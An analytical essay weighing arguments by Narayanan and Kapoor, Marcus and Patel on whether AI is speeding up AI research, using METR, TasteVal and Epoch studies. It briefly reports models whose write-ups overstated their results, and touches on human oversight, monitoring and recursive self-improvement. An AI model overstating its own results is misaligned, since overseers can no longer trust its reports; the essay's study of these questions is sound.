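Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, but they object to the familiar picture of a single scale of intelligence on which AI passes mice, chimpanzees and then people. They argue that intelligence is poorly defined across species and can't be measured along a single dimension. In their view, power matters instead, meaning the ability to change one's environment.

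People today have far more power than their distant ancestors because they have better knowledge and tools, though their biology is nearly the same. Chollet similarly claims that people's surroundings limit them more than their brains do. Since AI is one of those tools, Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI acting alone with people who use AI, and expect the people to keep up in most areas.

Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that chess is an exception. A person working with a chess program can do little better than play the program's moves. They attribute this to speed and think few real tasks are like chess. AI research may be one of them, though, if agents can run experiments around the clock and a person who checks each step only slows them down. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that if people had to approve every action, they would either approve actions without really checking them or lose out to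 less careful competitors. They prefer audits, monitoring and strict limits on what a system can access, and they expect businesses to want these because badly controlled AI makes expensive mistakes.

That is partly a recommendation. Narayanan said in the keynote that keeping AI from acting alone in dangerous ways would take hard work and was not guaranteed to succeed. He may well be right that people can choose this future, but they could also fail to choose it, so the choice is not a reason to think that a powerful system is impossible.

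### Forecasting and persuasion

Narayanan and Kapoor think that in many areas people already perform close to the best possible level, because the remaining error comes from chance. They also made a testable prediction that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple tools, at forecasting political events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own self-interest.

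Narayanan and Kapoor's claim about forecasting depends on how much of an event's outcome is due to chance. Suppose a candidate has a 70% chance of winning and no available information could make the outcome more certain. A perfect forecaster would say 70% and have an average squared error of 0.21. Someone who said 60% would have an error of 0.22, so even a superhuman system could hardly do better than a competent person. But if a system could find information that justified 95% confidence, its average error would fall to about 0.05. Narayanan and Kapoor assume that such information mostly doesn't exist, and they give no measurement of how accurate forecasts can be.

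*AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. This isn't quite what Narayanan and Kapoor predicted. In their essay, they had already discussed an earlier test in which people could donate a £20 bonus to charity, and objected that people often donate willingly. Giving to a good cause costs money, but it is very different from doing something dangerous or ruinous because a machine recommended it.

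The study does undermine their reason for the prediction. If AI can raise nearly three times as much as professionals, the professionals were far from the limit of persuasion. The prediction may still hold for serious acts against self-interest, where people could be much harder to persuade, but it now needs a reason specific to those acts.

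## Marcus: why faster coding is not a path to general intelligence

Gary Marcus doubts that using AI to speed up programming is bringing general intelligence any closer. Narayanan and Kapoor mostly ask what would happen if AI research sped up, whereas Marcus thinks the speedup so far is of the wrong kind. He argued this in June 2026 in a short reply to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a report on how much of its work the company had handed to its model, Claude.

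### What Anthropic reported

Anthropic reported that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase, up from a few percent before February 2025. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic admits that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it counts lines of code and not their value. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median estimate was that they produced about four times as much as they would have without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. Redwood Research, in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, also doubts that AI was as useful as making every activity, including meetings and thinking, four times faster.

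Claude performs best when someone else sets the goal. For example, Anthropic asks each new model to speed up a small training program. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster.

The evidence on judgment is weaker. Anthropic asked models to suggest the next step at 129 moments when its researchers had gone off course. Another copy of Claude, given the outcome of each session, rated Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the researcher's 64% of the time. At 127 other moments, when the researcher's next step was already strong, it rated the models' suggestions better only about 20% of the time.

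### Marcus's reply

In *No need to panic about Anthropic's new blog*, Marcus accepts that the progress in coding is real. But he calls Anthropic's report something of a "bait and switch", because the company warns about losing control of AI but demonstrates "just faster coding" under human control. He defines AGI as a machine that can do anything a human can, autonomously. He thinks AGI is harder than recursive self-improvement and will need new ideas, which better code won't supply.

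Marcus uses "recursive self-improvement" loosely, to mean AI that helps human programmers, and AGI is plainly harder than that. Anthropic uses the term more strictly, to mean a system that can design its own successor without help. It is much less obvious that AGI is harder than this, because such a system would already have much of what Marcus thinks is missing.

*Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, by Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, argues that general intelligence means flexible, reliable competence in unfamiliar situations, and that high test scores don't establish it. It says today's models still depend on people to define tasks, evaluate results and correct mistakes. In one experiment it cites, models and people rated the reliability of news sources. They often reached the same verdict, but the models stayed confident when the evidence was thin, while people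 often withheld judgment. According to Antithesis' *Gary Marcus in conversation with Will Wilson*, a summary of a 2026 talk, Marcus thinks AGI also needs better models of the world and better reasoning about time and space. He expects this to take at least a decade.

Even if Marcus is right, faster coding could help people find the new ideas. One Anthropic employee said people have the ideas and the models implement and test them about ten times faster than before. If researchers have to try hundreds of ideas to find one that works, the extra speed brings AGI closer. It helps much less if the right idea is in a direction nobody at these companies is exploring. Anthropic concedes that good research judgment might require a replacement for the transformer, the design behind all the leading models. But it thinks this is unlikely, and points out that most progress between such breakthroughs is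 incremental.

### Neural networks and symbolic tools

Marcus also credits the recent gains in coding to harnesses and symbolic tools added to the neural network, and thinks that pure deep learning "has largely hit a wall". Symbolic tools use explicit rules and programs, whereas a neural network stores what it has learned as billions of numbers.

The ARC-AGI-3 results partly support Marcus, since better harnesses raised the scores of unchanged models. But scores also rose sharply with the harness unchanged, so the models were improving too. Because developers now train models on problems whose answers a program checks, it is hard to say what still counts as pure deep learning.

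If Marcus is right that harnesses are driving progress, his conclusion is harder to defend. Harnesses are ordinary software, which coding agents are good at writing, so a system that was good at little except coding could still improve them.

His more recent statements are about regulation and money. In September 2026 he argued that self-regulation by AI companies was "not enough", in the words of the PBS News headline *Self-regulation 'not enough' for AI safety, Gary Marcus says* (2026), so he is concerned about AI despite his doubts about AGI. In *The great Generative AI unraveling* (2026), Marcus argued that AI companies still lacked reliable products and profits, though he admitted that their high valuations had lasted much longer than he expected. Three days later, in *Game over, man?* (2026), he wrote that the bubble seemed to have popped. A funding collapse could slow AI research,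 but it would also slow a fully general system.

### Coding is only part of the work

In a hypothetical 100-hour research project, coding takes 50 hours, choosing experiments and judging their results takes 30, and waiting for experiments to run takes 20.

| Illustration, in hours | Coding | Choosing and judging | Waiting | Total | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | 50 | 30 | 20 | 100 | – |
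| AI makes coding 10 times faster | 5 | 30 | 20 | 55 | 1.8 times |
| AI also makes choosing and judging 10 times faster | 5 | 3 | 20 | 28 | 3.6 times |

Even if coding took no time, the project would still need 50 hours, so faster coding alone could at most double its speed. If AI also took over choosing and judging, the limit would rise to five times the original speed, and the remaining time would be spent on experiments. Better choices could reduce that time, because a researcher who picks good experiments needs fewer of them.

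Anthropic has already run into a bottleneck of this kind, because people can't review code as fast as Claude writes it. Still, it argues that progress would keep compounding even if Claude never developed good research judgment, because setting the direction is only a "single-digit fraction" of the work. If that fraction is 5%, AI could make the work at most 20 times faster. To speed it up further, AI would have to take over the last 5% as well. Marcus could therefore be right that faster coding won't lead to runaway progress, but AI research could still become many times faster.

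### Patel's case for narrow researchers

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks a narrow system could produce a general one. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he predicts that by 2030 AI will be at least as good as the best human experts in every field. He doesn't think today's models are general. In a follow-up discussion, *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he says that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't be his video editor.

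Patel argues that AI research has many checkable measures of success, and that a better learning method tends to improve a model at many things at once. Researchers invented the transformer for translation, and it also worked for writing text and generating images. They developed reasoning models on high school mathematics and simple coding problems, and those models are now useful in many other fields. Patel expects AI that is good at machine-learning research to make as much progress in a single year as separates GPT-3 from GPT-6.

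Patel also answers Marcus's demand for new ideas. He quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions in mathematics. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without that ability. He thinks the ability matters even less in AI research, because mathematicians want to understand things, while AI companies mainly want whatever makes a model better. Even the transformer may not have required a major new idea. Several researchers had already identified attention, its central mechanism, and Patel's friend Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, thinks someone could have invented the transformer two years earlier. If so, there is no sharp line between a new idea and a clever combination of old ones. But the right combination is much easier to recognize after it has worked.

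Cindy Wu objected on X that before a system can improve its score on a measure, someone has to define the measure. A system can learn to score well on a poor measure without getting better at what matters. She thinks turning vague goals into measures that can't be gamed is most of the work of making AGI.

Patel answers that good measures already exist. Developers can check how well a model predicts text it has never seen, how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game, or how many open mathematics problems it solves. They could also test whether a model trained only on material from before 1700 can work out general relativity. As for the training data, Patel and a Princeton student, Jerry Han, compared public datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2026. They found that better data explained more of the progress than better designs did, and that the data had improved mainly through better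 filtering and generation of artificial text. Machine-learning researchers can improve filtering and text generation without being experts in anything else, so Patel expects that AI could too.

This is a good answer for the early stage of training, where predicting text is the goal. It is less convincing for general intelligence. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 already play the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 almost perfectly. Yet Hong (2026) tested these two models and four others on real tasks from Epoch AI's work in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee. The leading models have nearly reached the top score on one of Patel's measures without becoming generally capable. Patel could reply that researchers can always move on to a harder measure, but then someone has to keep inventing measures, which is the work Wu says Patel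 overlooks.

Patel's argument also requires improvements found in small experiments to hold up in large models. In an experiment that Anthropic described in its June report, AI agents worked on how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. They tried to close the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two people closed 23% of the gap in about a week, and the agents closed 97%. But the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models, and people had chosen the problem and the scoring method.

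### Has faster coding sped up AI progress?

The most detailed outside evidence is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the speedup.

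Both figures are uncertain. METR would not be surprised if the true speedup were 1.3 or 3 times. Its main estimate from benchmarks is 1.9 times, but other analyses of the scores range from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Salvaggio points out that the company was about to go public. But Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the speedup.

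If the pace doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would have been 1.2 times the old one, so AI raised it by about two thirds. That is far less than the eightfold increase in code or the staff's own estimate of a fourfold increase in output. The figures cover different periods and measure different things, but we would expect a gap like this if coding is only part of the work.

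Even so, models improving two thirds faster is more than "just faster coding". If Marcus's decade of research went twice as fast, it would take five years. But METR measured progress on well-specified tasks, and nobody knows whether the search for new ideas has sped up as much.

METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement perhaps less than a year away. This assumes that AI will take over the rest of the research as readily as it took over coding, which Marcus disputes. Patel cites a later Anthropic report that Claude "leads" more than 26% of the company's AI research and development as of August, up from under 1% in February, which suggests that AI has begun to take over the rest. An AI that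 leads a project can still be under human control, but Marcus's description of a coding tool fits less well than it did in June.

### Can AI do the rest of the research?

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested research judgment separately from coding. The model under test proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a fixed coding agent wrote and ran all the code. Each of the eight AI research tasks allowed up to 40 hours of computing on a single chip. The study compared each model with the best attempt by human experts, 24 in all and at least two per task, who worked under the same conditions. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computing time, with a 95% range of 1.15 to 4.37. In the invented project above, this would cut the waiting time from 20 hours to about 9 and the total from 28 to about 17, a speedup of six times.

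This is strong evidence against the idea that AI contributes only faster coding, since Opus 5.5 wrote none of the experiment code. But every task came with a clear score, and the models didn't have to choose the problem. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring from an older model, Opus 5.0, on four of the tasks, its efficiency fell from 1.12 times the experts' to 0.54. Four tasks are too few to be sure of the drop, and the experts never had to work without the scores. The models' speed at matching the experts has also improved much more quickly than their ability to surpass them. Their efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, while their final scores have doubled about every 15 months.

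The models were also worse than the experts at deciding whether a result was real. The strongest experts first measured how much results varied between identical runs, and later ignored any gain smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated a run. This resembles the overconfidence that Marcus and his coauthors described in the news ratings.

Jaffe and Sherburn also checked 540 of the models' submissions for new ideas and found none with a major component that was new to the literature. This gives Marcus little support, because the experts invented nothing either. Of their submissions, 20% followed an existing recipe, 72% combined published methods and 8% modified one. The tasks therefore show that AI can do well at research without inventing anything, but not whether people are better at inventing.

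Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) tested invention more directly. It asked models to find a training method as good as one that people had recently developed, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The models had never seen that method. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, despite thousands of dollars of computing, and their write-ups overstated the results. This is the best experimental support for Marcus's view that coding skill doesn't supply new ideas. However, the test used only one method, and the comparison was demanding because published methods are the ones that worked, while many human attempts fail. Two newer models did better, but they already knew about the method, so their results are weak evidence about their ability to invent.

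In the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, the original authors rejected both of the papers that agents produced, mainly because of poor judgment rather than poor code. This also supports Marcus, but his view of harnesses suggests a remedy. The team used general-purpose harnesses with few changes, so a harness designed for research might have kept the agents from giving up on good approaches too early. If better harnesses don't fix the problem, Marcus will have a stronger case that AI needs something new.

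In all of these experiments, people chose the question. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), a coding agent instead chose its own questions and wrote five papers. AI reviewers rated the papers acceptable or borderline for a workshop but not good enough for a main conference, and scored them low on novelty and generality. Nobody had checked whether these reviewers agreed with human ones. In development runs, the kind of research the agent did depended on the one or two sentences that set its research area, so it was not choosing its questions entirely by itself.
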